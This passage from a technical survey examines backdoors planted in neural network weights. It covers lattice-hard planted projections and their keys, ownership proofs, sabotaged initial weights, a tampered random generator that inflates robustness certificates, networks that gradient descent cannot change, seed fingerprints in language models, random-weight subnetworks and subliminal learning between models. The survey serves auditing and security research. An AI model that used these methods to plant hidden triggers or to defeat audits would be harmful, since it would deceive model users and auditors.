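They also prove hardness for matrices with many rows. Their argument starts from an arbitrary lattice and scatters Gaussian points so widely that each point's position within the lattice's repeating cell looks uniformly random. These positions form the columns of a random matrix. A collision finder returns signs that make the columns nearly cancel when summed. Adding the original points with the same signs gives a point close to a lattice point, and this lattice point is closer to the origin than the starting basis vectors are. A fast collision finder would therefore find short vectors in any lattice.

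In their 2025 paper, Bogdanov and colleagues give a shorter argument that uses CLWE, the problem behind the cosine key. If the Gaussian vectors in a set of CLWE samples are the columns of A, a collision finder supplies small whole-number weights that make the weighted sum of the columns nearly zero. Applying the same weights to the samples' fractional parts nearly cancels the secret and leaves only the small errors, so the total is close to a whole number. If the fractional parts were random, the total could be anything. The collision finder would therefore solve CLWE by making the two cases distinguishable.

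These results concern honest matrices, and planting a solution might make solutions easier to find. A small total variation distance doesn't rule this out. For example, a distance of 3.5% would allow an attacker to succeed on 1% of planted matrices and no honest ones. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure, based on the ratio E[N²]/E[N]² calculated above. An attacker who succeeds on planted matrices with probability p must succeed on honest ones with probability at least p² divided by this ratio. A success rate of 1% on planted matrices would therefore imply a rate of at least about 0.01% on honest ones, which would still contradict the lattice assumption.

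That assumption drew new scrutiny in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a faster quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the algorithm applies to structured problems such as Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, whose lattices have extra algebraic symmetry. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), three independent researchers call the attack completely impractical because it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe. The planted projection relies on unstructured lattices, which lack the extra symmetry. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic said that three other papers released the same day raised its confidence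 in unstructured lattices.

Even an efficient method for solving lattice problems wouldn't help an auditor detect the planting, because the bound on the total variation distance doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. But such a method might let other people find collisions without the key, which could make the key worthless.

### Conditions on the rest of the network

The theorem has three conditions. The first layer must be a frozen Gaussian matrix that compresses its input. The inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range, because with arbitrary real inputs anyone could find vectors with Ax = 0 by linear algebra. Finally, the later layers, taken together as a function g, must be bi-Lipschitz, which means that for some positive constants α and β,

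α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖

for all u and v.

The upper bound makes the key work, because g can't magnify the tiny difference between Ax and A(x+z) by more than a factor of β. The proof that nobody else can produce collisions needs the lower bound, which guarantees that any two inputs with nearly equal outputs also have nearly equal projections. Finding such a pair therefore means solving the hard problem in the first layer. Without the lower bound, g could map very different vectors to nearly the same output, and an attacker might find a collision in the later layers instead.

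The backdoor's strength is the smallest output difference that an efficient attacker can reach, divided by the largest difference the key produces. The key's difference is at most about β√(nm)/2^(n/m), while under the lattice assumption an attacker can't get far below α. Ignoring constants and a small power of m, the strength is therefore at least

(α/β) · 2^(n/m)/√(nm).

(The published proof loses a factor of √n in its bound for the key and gives away the same factor in its bound for the attacker, so the final ratio is right.)

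The exponential term can offset a lot of distortion. Bogdanov and colleagues use leaky ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and multiply negative ones by a small slope, commonly 0.01. Each layer of these can reduce α/β by a factor of 100. With m = 100, n = 10,000 and ten such layers, the formula still gives a strength of about 10⁷ if the trained matrices cause no further distortion. But the hardness proof is about what happens as m grows. For m = 100 it relies on lattices in 100 dimensions, where existing programs can find short vectors. Collisions may still be hard to find at that size, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

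The strength also depends on the numerical format. The proof allows the weights to have as many digits as necessary. A standard 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 entries, and projecting it to 1,000 numbers gives a strength of about 10⁴¹ before any loss in later layers. This requires the product of each row with z to be about 10⁻⁴³. If Snoogle stored the weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers, rounding would typically leave a product of about 10⁻⁵, and the same formula would give a strength of only a few thousand, which two layers of leaky ReLUs could eliminate.

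The bi-Lipschitz condition excludes most classifiers. A layer that reduces 256 numbers to ten class scores must give some different vectors the same scores. Ordinary ReLUs also violate the condition because they turn every negative number into zero. The key still works in such networks, and the planting is just as hard to detect. But collisions are also easier to find without the key, so the theorem no longer shows that the key gives its holder an advantage.

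### What the key can do

Unlike the cosine key, which reverses the model's answer, this key preserves it, and its holder can't choose what that answer is. For a bank customer who wants a loan, the key is useful only with an application the model would already approve.

The alteration is also limited. Adding z raises about half the entries by one unit and lowers the rest by one, in a fixed random pattern that the holder can't choose. The holder can add 2z or 20z instead, but this multiplies the small output difference by the same number. In a picture with 256 grey levels, a change of one level is invisible, and a much larger one looks like random speckle. Giving a speckled picture of a boot the same output as a clean one is arguably the correct behaviour for a model.

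The key would do more harm where every entry has its own meaning, as in a record with thousands of numerical fields. It could also defeat a system that uses the projection as a fingerprint, for example to check whether someone has altered a file. Bogdanov and colleagues mention false negatives and planted false positives in sensitive systems, but they do not demonstrate such an attack.

A single observed use reveals z, as with the cosine key, and multiplying z by A confirms that it works. This isn't mathematical proof against Snoogle, because honest matrices have such vectors too. But if nobody can find one in an honest matrix, a customer having one is strong evidence that somebody planted it.

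### Proving who made a model

For the same reason, a company can use the key openly to prove that a model is its own. In the scheme Bogdanov and colleagues propose, the company plants z before training and reveals it if there is a dispute. A verifier runs the model on the all-zero input and on z, and accepts the claim if the two outputs are close enough. The verifier needs only these two queries, not access to the weights. Planting z barely changes the distribution of models that training produces, so it shouldn't affect how well the model works.

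Once the company has revealed z, anyone can present it as their own. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the company instead use a zero-knowledge proof to convince a verifier that it knows a suitable z without revealing it. Such proofs are slow for general statements, but the researchers expect them to be practical here because the check is simple.

The scheme identifies whoever drew the first layer, although the paper describes it as identifying who trained the model. If a software library supplied the frozen matrix, the library's author could hold the key to every model built on it. A model with a copied matrix and entirely new later layers would also pass the original company's check, provided that those layers don't magnify small differences too much. A company that proves ownership this way also proves that it can produce collisions nobody else can find, which its customers may not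 like.

### The clothing network

To show that a network can satisfy the conditions and still learn, Bogdanov and colleagues trained one on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing. A frozen 256 × 784 matrix reduces the 784 pixels of each picture to 256 numbers, and the later layers turn these into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for similar pictures. An extra term in training keeps the later matrices from shrinking or stretching distances too much. The network outputs an embedding because a ten-class output would break the bi-Lipschitz condition.

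A linear classifier on the embeddings reaches about 89% accuracy on test pictures, compared with at most about 84% for purely linear models, so a network of this type can learn something useful. Reducing the contrast of the pictures after training, to leave room for a visible multiple of z, lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. The paper reports that the embeddings of a picture and its altered version can be orders of magnitude closer together than those of two ordinary pictures of the same type of clothing, depending on how small κ is.

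They did not estimate the total variation distance for this network. The formulas give no useful guarantee at this size, since √(m/n) is 0.57 and 2^(n/m)/√(nm) is about 0.02, far below 1, where a key becomes meaningful. Both bounds omit their constants, so the true values could be better.

The true distance is probably better. In *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron*, Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) study the same kind of planting in matrices whose entries are all +1 or −1, with a fixed ratio of rows to columns. They show that if κ is above its limit, N(A)/E[N] approaches a lognormal distribution instead of settling at 1. As the matrix grows, the planted and honest distributions therefore don't converge, but no test becomes nearly perfect either. For the proportions of the clothing network, their formula gives a total variation distance of about 0.07.

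The sum of the squared weights can also help reveal planting in a Gaussian matrix, but not in a ±1 matrix, where it is always mn. Adding this effect to the formula raises the estimated distance to about 0.17. This extension to Gaussian matrices is a rough calculation, not a published theorem. If it is right, an auditor with unlimited time could tell a planted clothing network from an honest one with about 59% accuracy, or 58% using the sum of squares alone.

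However, the planting is as weak as the formula suggests. At this size, κ can't go much below 0.15 without making the planting detectable in principle. At that value, adding z to a picture moves its projection by about 39. Changing a single pixel by one grey level, which anyone can do without knowing z, moves it by only about 16.

An attacker without the key also does better with large changes, so the key should be compared with another change to every pixel, not with a change to one. The attacker can compute a vector x with Ax = 0, scale it to a typical size of 70 grey levels per pixel, and round it to whole numbers. The rounding errors move the projection by about 130. Adding 70z changes the pixels by the same typical amount but moves the projection by about 2,700. A key that is statistically hidden in this layer therefore gives the attacker no advantage, because ordinary linear algebra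 finds collisions about 20 times closer without it.

### Much smaller plants

A second experiment seems to show the opposite. Bogdanov and colleagues planted keys in single matrices A with 100 columns and 10, 20 or 30 rows, then ran three algorithms to look for competing vectors x, with entries −1, 0 and 1, that make Ax short. The first algorithm picks the shortest column of A. The other two come from their 2025 paper: one rounds a vector with Ax = 0, and the other chooses the entries of x one column at a time. They kept the best of 100 runs for each of these two. The column-by-column method always did best, but its Ax was still hundreds of millions of times longer than the one from the planted key.

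The last two columns of this table are not from the paper. The first estimates the shortest planted length for which a random matrix with nothing planted in it would still have about one solution. The second gives the value of the strength formula without its constants. The estimates assume a matrix scaled down by √n because the reported lengths fit that scaling.

| Rows m | Length of Az for the planted key | Best search | Shortest statistically hidden key | 2^(n/m)/√(nm) |
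|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 | 0.002 | 32 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.2 |

A statistically hidden key would be about 13 times better than the best search result with ten rows, about equal to it with 20, and worse with 30. The formula predicts the same pattern. The enormous advantage in the experiment comes from planting keys far below the statistical limit. A random matrix with ten rows and no planted key has fewer than 10⁻⁷⁰ solutions of that quality on average, and one with more rows has even fewer. An auditor with unlimited time who found such a vector would therefore have proof that it was planted.

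Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that keys this small are no longer statistically hidden. They think it quite plausible that the keys are still computationally hidden, meaning that no efficient test could find them, but they leave this open. If they are right, small layers could hide very strong keys after all. The keys would have the same kind of protection as the cosine backdoor, but without a proof like the one for that backdoor.

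The evidence for this is thin. The three searches look for any z that makes Az short, and don't exploit cases where Az is unusually short. A fourth, based on lattice reduction, does find the key if κ is small enough, so the planter can't make κ arbitrarily small. Bogdanov and colleagues also tested the rows of one planted matrix for normality, and every row passed. But that test checks only the distribution of the weights in a row, while planting changes their sum after they are multiplied by the secret signs z, so a row could pass even if that sum were exactly zero.

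## What can be hidden in the seed or the initial weights, and does it survive training?

The backdoors described so far sit in layers that stay fixed after delivery. An attacker could also tamper with the initial weights, or with the seed and generator that produce them, but anything planted there must survive training to be useful.

### Sabotage with rearranged weights

*On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* (Grosse, Trost and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attack on initial weights that did not involve a backdoor. The attacker draws the weights at random as usual and then changes only their order, which leaves their histogram, average and variance unchanged.

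The attack relies on ReLUs turning negative sums into zero. Take a network whose inputs are pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacker gives about half the units in the first layer all the negative weights, so they output zero for every picture. The other half get the positive weights and stay active. In the second layer, the attacker puts positive weights on the connections from the inactive units and negative weights on those from the active ones. Every sum in the second layer is then negative, so that layer outputs zero for every picture. Training can't repair this, because gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would affect the output, and here small changes have no effect.

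A network that learned nothing would arouse suspicion, so Grosse and colleagues shifted the arrangement of the initial weights to leave a few units working. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy then never exceeded 50%, where untampered initial weights easily give more than 98%. On Fashion-MNIST it fell from over 90% to slightly more than 50%. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, still followed a normal-looking curve. They also looked at 115 questions about failing networks on programming forums and found only four where the advice might have led someone to the cause.

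This is sabotage rather than a backdoor, because it has no key, it harms everyone who uses the model, and the bank's test on past applications would reveal it. An auditor who looked at the order of the weights would also find the cause quickly, since the probability that all 784 of a unit's weights are negative is 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶, if they were drawn honestly.

In a milder version of the attack, which grouped only the smallest 20% of the weights in this way, most networks took longer to train but eventually reached normal accuracy. When the attack grouped more than 30%, every network stayed at the level of guessing. Grosse and colleagues conclude that a network can recover once some of its weights have a chance of being updated. In these fully connected networks, the harmful initialization lasted only where it cut off the gradient.

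### A tampered generator

An attacker could also change the random number generator. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) falsified a safety certificate this way without changing the model's weights.

The certificate comes from randomised smoothing, which runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If this answer has probability p and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then no change to the input smaller than the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the smoothed answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This simple form of the formula gives all other answers a combined probability of 1 − p. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32 for p = 0.9 and 0.58 for p = 0.99. Anyone who can make the classifier give the same answer on more of the noisy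 copies can therefore inflate the radius.

Dahiya and colleagues modified PCG64, the default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library. NumPy makes each Gaussian number from 64 random bits, one of which sets the sign. Their strongest attack makes every number positive. The noise then brightens all the copies by a similar amount and varies only 60% as much as it should, which helps to explain why the copies agree more. In tests on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, the certified radius rose by a factor of up to 81. That was the most extreme image. The radius more than doubled for 18% of the images and shrank for 24%. (These shares leave out images for which the attack changed the predicted class.)

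The paper's claim that the tests suggested by NIST, the US standards institute, fail to detect such an attack is true only of weaker versions and short samples. On samples of a million bits, the version with the factor of 81 failed NIST's simplest test, which compares the numbers of ones and zeros, in all 1,000 runs. The sign attack that was hardest to detect, which inflated the radius by a factor of at most 18, passed that test in 299 of 1,000 runs, where a good generator should pass at least 980. Its pass rate dropped clearly only for samples longer than about 100,000 bits, while NIST recommends a minimum of 100 bits for this test.

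The reported pass rates fit a generator that makes about one in five negative numbers positive. A million bits make 15,625 Gaussian numbers, so about 1,560 sign bits would change, while the number of ones normally varies by 500. With 100,000 bits, the change and the normal variation are about equal. But the tampering also makes 60% of the Gaussian numbers positive, which an auditor would notice by counting signs in a sample of 1,000. The NIST tests are weak here because they treat all bits alike, although one bit in 64 sets the sign.

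Dahiya and colleagues ran a normality test on 5,000 Gaussian numbers, and it easily detected this version. It missed another version, which moved some of the numbers closer to zero and inflated the radius by a factor of up to six. They recommend adding several tests for Gaussian numbers to the official standards, run on samples of around 100,000 numbers.

NIST decided to revise the test suite in April 2022, before this paper appeared, according to its *Random Bit Generation RBG* page. NIST says the revision will reject the suite's use for assessing cryptographic generators, but the version it offers for download still dates from 2010, with software corrections from 2014. A separate NIST standard, SP 800-90A, specifies how to build generators, though an approved design protects users only if somebody also checks that the software follows it. NIST invited comments on a new revision of that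 standard until November 2025 (*Random Number Generation Using DRBGs*), and the work was still under way in April 2026, according to a conference announcement, ICMC's *NIST Update on SP 800-90A (DRBGs)* (2026).

The history of this standard shows that the threat is realistic. Dahiya and colleagues recount that the US National Security Agency pushed to include a generator with a suspected backdoor, and that the security company RSA made that generator the default in one of its encryption libraries.

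### What the choice of a seed can hide

With an honest generator, an attacker who can choose only the seed has much less room. Consider the cosine layer again. The average of cos(2π⟨g,s⟩) over all features is −1 for a perfect key s, while in an honest layer with 10,000 features it typically differs from zero by about 0.007. An attacker who fixed s and tried all 4.3 billion seeds of 32 bits could expect a best value of about −0.04. This "key" would reverse about 4% of the signal, so it would be practically useless. (Certified seeds, a remedy discussed later, rely on this kind of limit.)

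Someone choosing a seed can still select for properties that arise fairly often with random seeds. According to a review of earlier work in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), the results of fine-tuning the language model BERT can vary substantially with the seed, partly because of the initial weights and partly the order of the data. Repeated pretraining of small language models with different seeds went broadly the same way, with a few outliers. A dishonest supplier could therefore try many seeds and deliver an unusually bad model, or report only an unusually good one.

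### A network that gradient descent can't change

The bank might try to break a backdoor it can't find by training Snoogle's model a little further on its own data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. They call a network persistent for a given loss if the gradient of the loss is zero at its current weights, so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. Their theorem turns any network of threshold units into a persistent one that gives the same answers. A threshold unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a certain value and 0 otherwise.

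The construction runs three copies of the network in parallel and adds a unit that takes a majority vote, outputting 1 if the copies' outputs sum to at least 1.5. If all three copies output 1, the sum is 3. Changing a single weight in one copy, by any amount, can at worst change that copy's output to 0, and a sum of 2 still gives a majority. The voting unit's threshold can also lie anywhere between 0 and 3 without changing the result of a unanimous vote. Since no single weight affects the final output, every entry of the gradient is zero, and gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged.

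The network is only about three times as large as the original and one layer deeper, but the result depends heavily on threshold units. Their output is constant except where it jumps, so even a single copy has a zero gradient unless some sum lies exactly on a threshold. The other two copies handle that case. The flat output is also why ordinary gradient descent can't train such networks. But ReLUs and cosines have slopes, so small changes to their weights usually affect the output.

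The theorem is also stated for every loss, but the proof covers only losses that depend on the weights only through the network's outputs. Many training methods add a penalty on large weights, and this penalty has its own gradient. A bank that trained the model further and saw no weights change would also have good reason to be suspicious.

The digital-signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues is a more realistic example. The bank's training data contain no valid signatures, so the part of the network that checks them outputs a negative number on every training example. If a ReLU follows, it turns this number into zero and blocks the gradient, as in the sabotaged networks of Grosse and colleagues. Training could then change the rest of the model while leaving the signature check intact.

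### Would planted random features survive?

Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their cosine and ReLU backdoors can survive gradient descent. A natural next target, they say, is a backdoor that is planted in the random initial weights and lasts through training. Collins and colleagues, who built the cosine backdoor in 2026, did not test whether it survives further training.

Some rough calculations, not taken from these papers, suggest why the answer may depend on the data. If training moved every weight by a random amount of about 0.01, or 1% of its typical size, each ⟨g,s⟩ for the cosine key of length 20 in the earlier example would move about 0.2 from its half-integer. By the kernel formula, the key would keep exp(−2π² × 0.2²), or 45%, of its effect. If the weights moved by 2%, it would keep 4%.

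But plain gradient descent changes g only by adding combinations of training inputs, because the derivative of ⟨g,x⟩ with respect to g is x. If the key is at right angles to all of those inputs, these steps never change ⟨g,s⟩. The key meets this condition if, for example, it alters only entries that are zero throughout the training data. A penalty on large weights would disrupt even this key, because shrinking g by 1% typically moves ⟨g,s⟩ by 0.2. The bank could also reject any input with values in fields that were always empty before.

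Random changes would affect the other two planted layers differently. In the random projection with 100 rows and 10,000 columns, a 1% change would raise the factor κ from about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to about 0.01. Ignoring constants, known algorithms reach 0.1 without a key, so the key's advantage would shrink from a factor of about 10²⁹ to about ten. The extra variance in the ReLU layer would hardly change, but the key to that layer gives little advantage even without the change.

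### Traces of the seed in language models

Experiments on language models show that training doesn't erase every trace of the initial weights. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random token sequences to untrained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. One model with 1.2 billion weights and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens predicted the same token after 6% of the sequences. With a different seed, its most common prediction was another token, which came up after 10% of them. The effect was far weaker in a small LLaMA-style model, whose most common predictions came up less than 0.1% of the time.

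The preference arises because a ReLU or similar function gives outputs with a positive average. For a ReLU with Gaussian inputs, 1/π (about 32%) of the squared length of the output vector comes from a part common to all inputs. The direction of this part depends only on the random weights that follow. In an untrained transformer, attention roughly averages the vectors at all positions so far. Averaging over T random tokens preserves the common part but divides the squared length of the rest by T. In a simplified model, the cosine similarity between the results for two unrelated sequences is therefore T/(T + π − 1), or 0.98 for 128 tokens. Almost all random sequences thus give vectors that point in nearly the same direction, and the model most often predicts the tokens whose output vectors happen to match it.

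Training replaces most of this with preferences learned from text. To test whether any of it remains, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025, *SeedPrints*) trained four small 12-layer models from different seeds on the same roughly 10 billion tokens in the same order. They gave every model, before and after training, the same random inputs, then compared the models in pairs. For each pair, they selected the outputs with low average values in both models and checked whether the two models ranked the random inputs in a similar order on each of those outputs. They then tested whether these rank correlations were higher than those between two sets of random numbers.

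All four trained models matched their own initial weights, with p-values between 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.007. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the models are unrelated.) The lowest p-value for a mismatched pair was 0.035, above the threshold of 0.01. All four models were trained on the same data in the same order, so the difference between matched and mismatched pairs must come from the initial weights.

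The trace is very faint. In one set of measurements on 10,000 random sequences, the average correlation was about 0.006, while chance alone gives a single output a correlation of around 0.007 in either direction. Detecting the trace therefore requires combining many outputs. If 50 outputs were independent, their average would vary by only about 0.001, so 0.006 would stand out. Such a small correlation can help identify a model's origin, but it doesn't let anyone control the model's answers. Tong and colleagues also planted nothing in the initial weights, so their experiment doesn't test whether a working backdoor would survive training. Their method needs the initial model, or a descendant of it, for comparison, and doesn't recover the seed from a finished model.

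Tong and colleagues also tested much larger models, including one that Meta made by training Llama 2 on a further 500 billion tokens. The test still detected the model's relationship to Llama 2, with a p-value of 0.002. This shows that a model's ancestry can remain detectable after long further training. But the result gives little information about the original seed, because the match may come from anything Llama 2 had learned before the further training began.

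Li and colleagues found a larger effect of the initial state, but it is the same for every seed. Averaging makes the vectors at later positions vary less, so the first token stands out before training begins. Trained language models often attend too much to this token. Rescaling the vectors to even out the variation almost removed this excess attention in a small model, without clearly harming its predictions. However, the rescaling stayed in place throughout training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the initial state.

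Other evidence suggests that the visible influence of the seed fades. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on the same data in the same order from different initial weights, using a classifier to identify which model had written a text. It reports results at six points between 10 billion and one trillion tokens, and finds that the models' behaviour converges with enough training. The two findings are compatible, since a faint pattern in the responses to random inputs need not affect ordinary writing. But the models that Tong and colleagues trained from known seeds had seen only about 10 billion tokens, the earliest point in the longer comparison.

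## Can behaviour be drawn out of random weights without training them?

Deleting some of the connections, or training only the layers around the random ones, can turn honestly drawn random weights into a working model without changing any of them. In a related experiment, a network learns a task from outputs unrelated to that task, provided it starts from the right random weights. In each case, an auditor needs to know where the behaviour came from to decide which parts to check.

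### Choosing which weights to keep

In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues gave every weight in a frozen random network a score. The network uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer and treats the rest as zero. Training changes only the scores. A weight's score rises when its connection would push the next unit in the direction that reduces the error. Training also updates the scores of unused weights, so a dropped connection can return. The final list of kept and dropped weights is called a mask.

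A network called Wide ResNet-50, with 69 million random weights and a mask that kept 30% of them, correctly classified 73.3% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. A fully trained ResNet-34, which has about as many weights as the mask kept, did equally well, while a fully trained Wide ResNet-50 reached 78.1%. The random weights in each layer of the masked network all had the same size and differed only in their signs. With Gaussian weights, accuracy was 68%.

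In tests on CIFAR-10, masks that kept between 30% and 70% of the weights worked best. Ramanujan and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible masks, which is largest when half the weights are kept. A mask that keeps every weight leaves the original random network, which performs at chance.

### Why a few random numbers are enough

The strong lottery ticket hypothesis is the claim that large random networks contain subnetworks that perform well without training, whereas the original lottery ticket hypothesis allows the subnetwork to be trained. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof of the strong version, by showing that a large enough random network can be pruned to approximate any smaller network with bounded weights. The proof replaced each weight of the smaller network with the closest of many random numbers. Getting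 within 0.01 of a weight between −1 and 1 this way takes about 100 random numbers, and getting within a millionth takes about a million.

Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, needed far fewer random numbers because they added several to approximate each target weight. Suppose the target weight is 0.5 and the random numbers are 0.83, −0.47, 0.29, −0.64 and 0.12. The closest single number is 0.29, which is off by 0.21. But five numbers have 32 subsets, and one of them, 0.83 − 0.47 + 0.12, adds up to 0.48, which is off by only 0.02.

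Each additional random number doubles the number of subsets, so halving the permitted error requires only about one more number. By a rough calculation, ten uniform random numbers between −1 and 1 have about six subsets whose sums lie within 0.01 of a target near zero, and 21 numbers have about 9,000.

In a network, the random numbers sit on parallel paths between an input and an output. If path i multiplies the input x by aᵢ, the output is x times the sum of the aᵢ, so deleting paths changes the weight. ReLUs complicate this because they block negative values. Pensia and colleagues use the identity wx = ReLU(wx) − ReLU(−wx) and approximate the two terms with separate groups of paths. The random network needs two layers for every layer of the target, and each must be wider by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the required precision.

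George Lueker proved the theorem behind this in 1998. *Revisiting the Random Subset Sum Problem* (da Cunha, D'Amore and colleagues, 2022) gives a more elementary proof. After drawing a new number X, one can reach a target z if z was already reachable, or if z − X was, by adding X. In a version for whole numbers, each draw increases the number of reachable targets by at least an eighth on average, until half of them are reachable. Later draws reach the rest. Because the growth is exponential, the number of draws needed is only logarithmic in the number of targets.

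Pensia and colleagues used random numbers to rebuild a trained network of 397,000 weights that recognised 97.19% of handwritten digits. To replace each weight, an optimisation program chose a subset from about 21 random numbers. The rebuilt network was just as accurate, but finding the subsets took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

### The newest bounds

Stored weights have limited precision, which the early proofs did not account for. *Quantization vs Pruning* (Kumar and Natale, 2025) proved that if the random network and the target network both take their weights from a finite set of values, pruning the random network can reproduce the target exactly. However, its bound on the probability of failure shrank slowly as the random network grew. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) proved a bound that shrinks exponentially,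 and covered exact and approximate copies in one theorem.

*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to the attention layers of transformers. An attention layer compares two vectors, the query and the key, which it computes with two separate matrices. Pruning one random matrix can't generally produce an arbitrary matrix, so approximating the two separately would fail. But only their product affects the comparison, so the proof treats the product as a single target matrix and approximates it with two random matrices, as in the earlier proofs. The theorem covers whole transformers only if they have no normalization layers, and practical language models have them.

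Pruning whole units requires a much larger random layer than pruning single weights. To approximate a single ReLU unit with d inputs to within ε, pruning weights takes a random layer of about d log(d/ε) units. Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026), in *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning*, prove that pruning units takes at least about d/ε units when the output weights are all 1, unless the layer is exponentially large in d. This is because each ReLU unit bends the output at its own place, so every unit kept adds a bend that the target doesn't have, and other units must cancel it. The number of possible subsets isn't the limit, since even 100 units have 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

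### Finding the subnetwork

The theorems prove that a good mask exists but don't give an efficient way to find one, and in the worst case the problem is NP-hard. *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, using a network with three hidden layers of 256 units. Masks that dropped a random 90% of the weights gave 8.9% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Two methods that choose the mask before any training reached at most about 11%. The method of Ramanujan and colleagues reached 77.7%.

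That method requires choosing in advance what share of each layer's weights to keep. Christopherson and colleagues let the real weights compete with an equal number of dummy weights fixed at zero, so that training sets the share for each layer. This raised accuracy to 82.7% with 81% of the weights dropped, or 78.0% with 90% dropped. The improvement is tiny when both methods actually drop the same share of weights. It is much larger when they are compared at the same requested share, because the new method often drops fewer weights than requested.

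### Random transformers with trained embeddings

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze all the weights in a transformer's inner layers at their random initial values and trained only the embeddings and the readout. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and adds another vector for the token's position. The inner layers process these vectors and pass the result to the readout.

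They tested networks with two inner layers and vectors of 1,024 entries on four tasks: finding the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by 199, finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in a sequence, adding two ten-digit numbers, and deciding whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The table gives median test accuracy over ten random draws.

| Task | Embeddings and readout trained | Only readout trained | Embeddings and readout trained, vectors with 16 entries |
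|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after addition | 100% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Finding a value | 100% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 27.3% | 26.6% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 92.3% | 87.3% |

Training only the readout, as reservoir computing does, was not enough. The embeddings also had to be trained to put the inputs in a form that the random layers could already process usefully. Zhong and Andreas found that, after this training, much of the variation in the inner vectors lay in a few directions. They describe training as selecting a small subspace in which the random network already performs the task.

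Random transformers did badly when the task required a lot of stored information. When memorising arbitrary associations, the random transformer stored 0.41 bits per trained weight, compared with 2.88 for a fully trained one. On simple children's stories, a random transformer with about ten million trained weights predicted text roughly as well as a fully trained one with 0.7 million. The random transformer's sentences were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

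A later comparison suggests that random inner layers are a poor substitute for trained ones. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compared six frozen random layers with six frozen layers from Gemma 4 31B, a pretrained language model. The random layers did worse on copying, addition and a third task with yes-or-no outputs, where their training loss stayed at the level of guessing for 50,000 steps.

### Learning digits from noise

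In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues trained two copies of a small digit classifier that started from the same random weights. Each copy had ten outputs for the digits and three auxiliary outputs with no meaning. They trained the first copy, the teacher, on the digit outputs only. They trained the second, the student, only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs. The student could then recognise digits, although it had never seen a label.

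Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this with 100 seeds, training each student on 60,000 pictures of pure noise. The students recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing, with individual results from 26% to 76%.

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about a single small training step. Let v be the change that one step of digit training makes to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix of slopes of the auxiliary outputs with respect to the weights, at the shared starting point. After the teacher's step, its auxiliary outputs differ from the student's by about Jv. If the student reduces the squared difference by gradient descent, its weights move by a positive multiple of JᵀJv. The inner product of this move with the teacher's is proportional to

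⟨v, JᵀJv⟩ = ‖Jv‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's step. The teacher stepped in the direction that reduces the digit error fastest, so the student's step reduces it too, as long as Jv isn't zero. This holds for small steps whatever the training pictures show. If the student starts from different weights, the argument fails because the difference between the outputs is no longer Jv.

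The theorem doesn't cover real training, which takes hundreds of steps. Kitkana and Arora found that 78% of the student's steps pointed in a direction that reduced the digit error. The alignment was very weak, with an average cosine of 0.0075. But when they removed the aligned part from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, even though the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the weak alignment caused the learning.

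The student's loss doesn't depend on the ten digit outputs, so training never changes the weights that lead directly to them. The student therefore recognises digits through a readout that still has its random initial values. The teacher's hidden layers adapted to a readout that started from the same values, which helps to explain why similar features would be of little use to a student with a different random readout.

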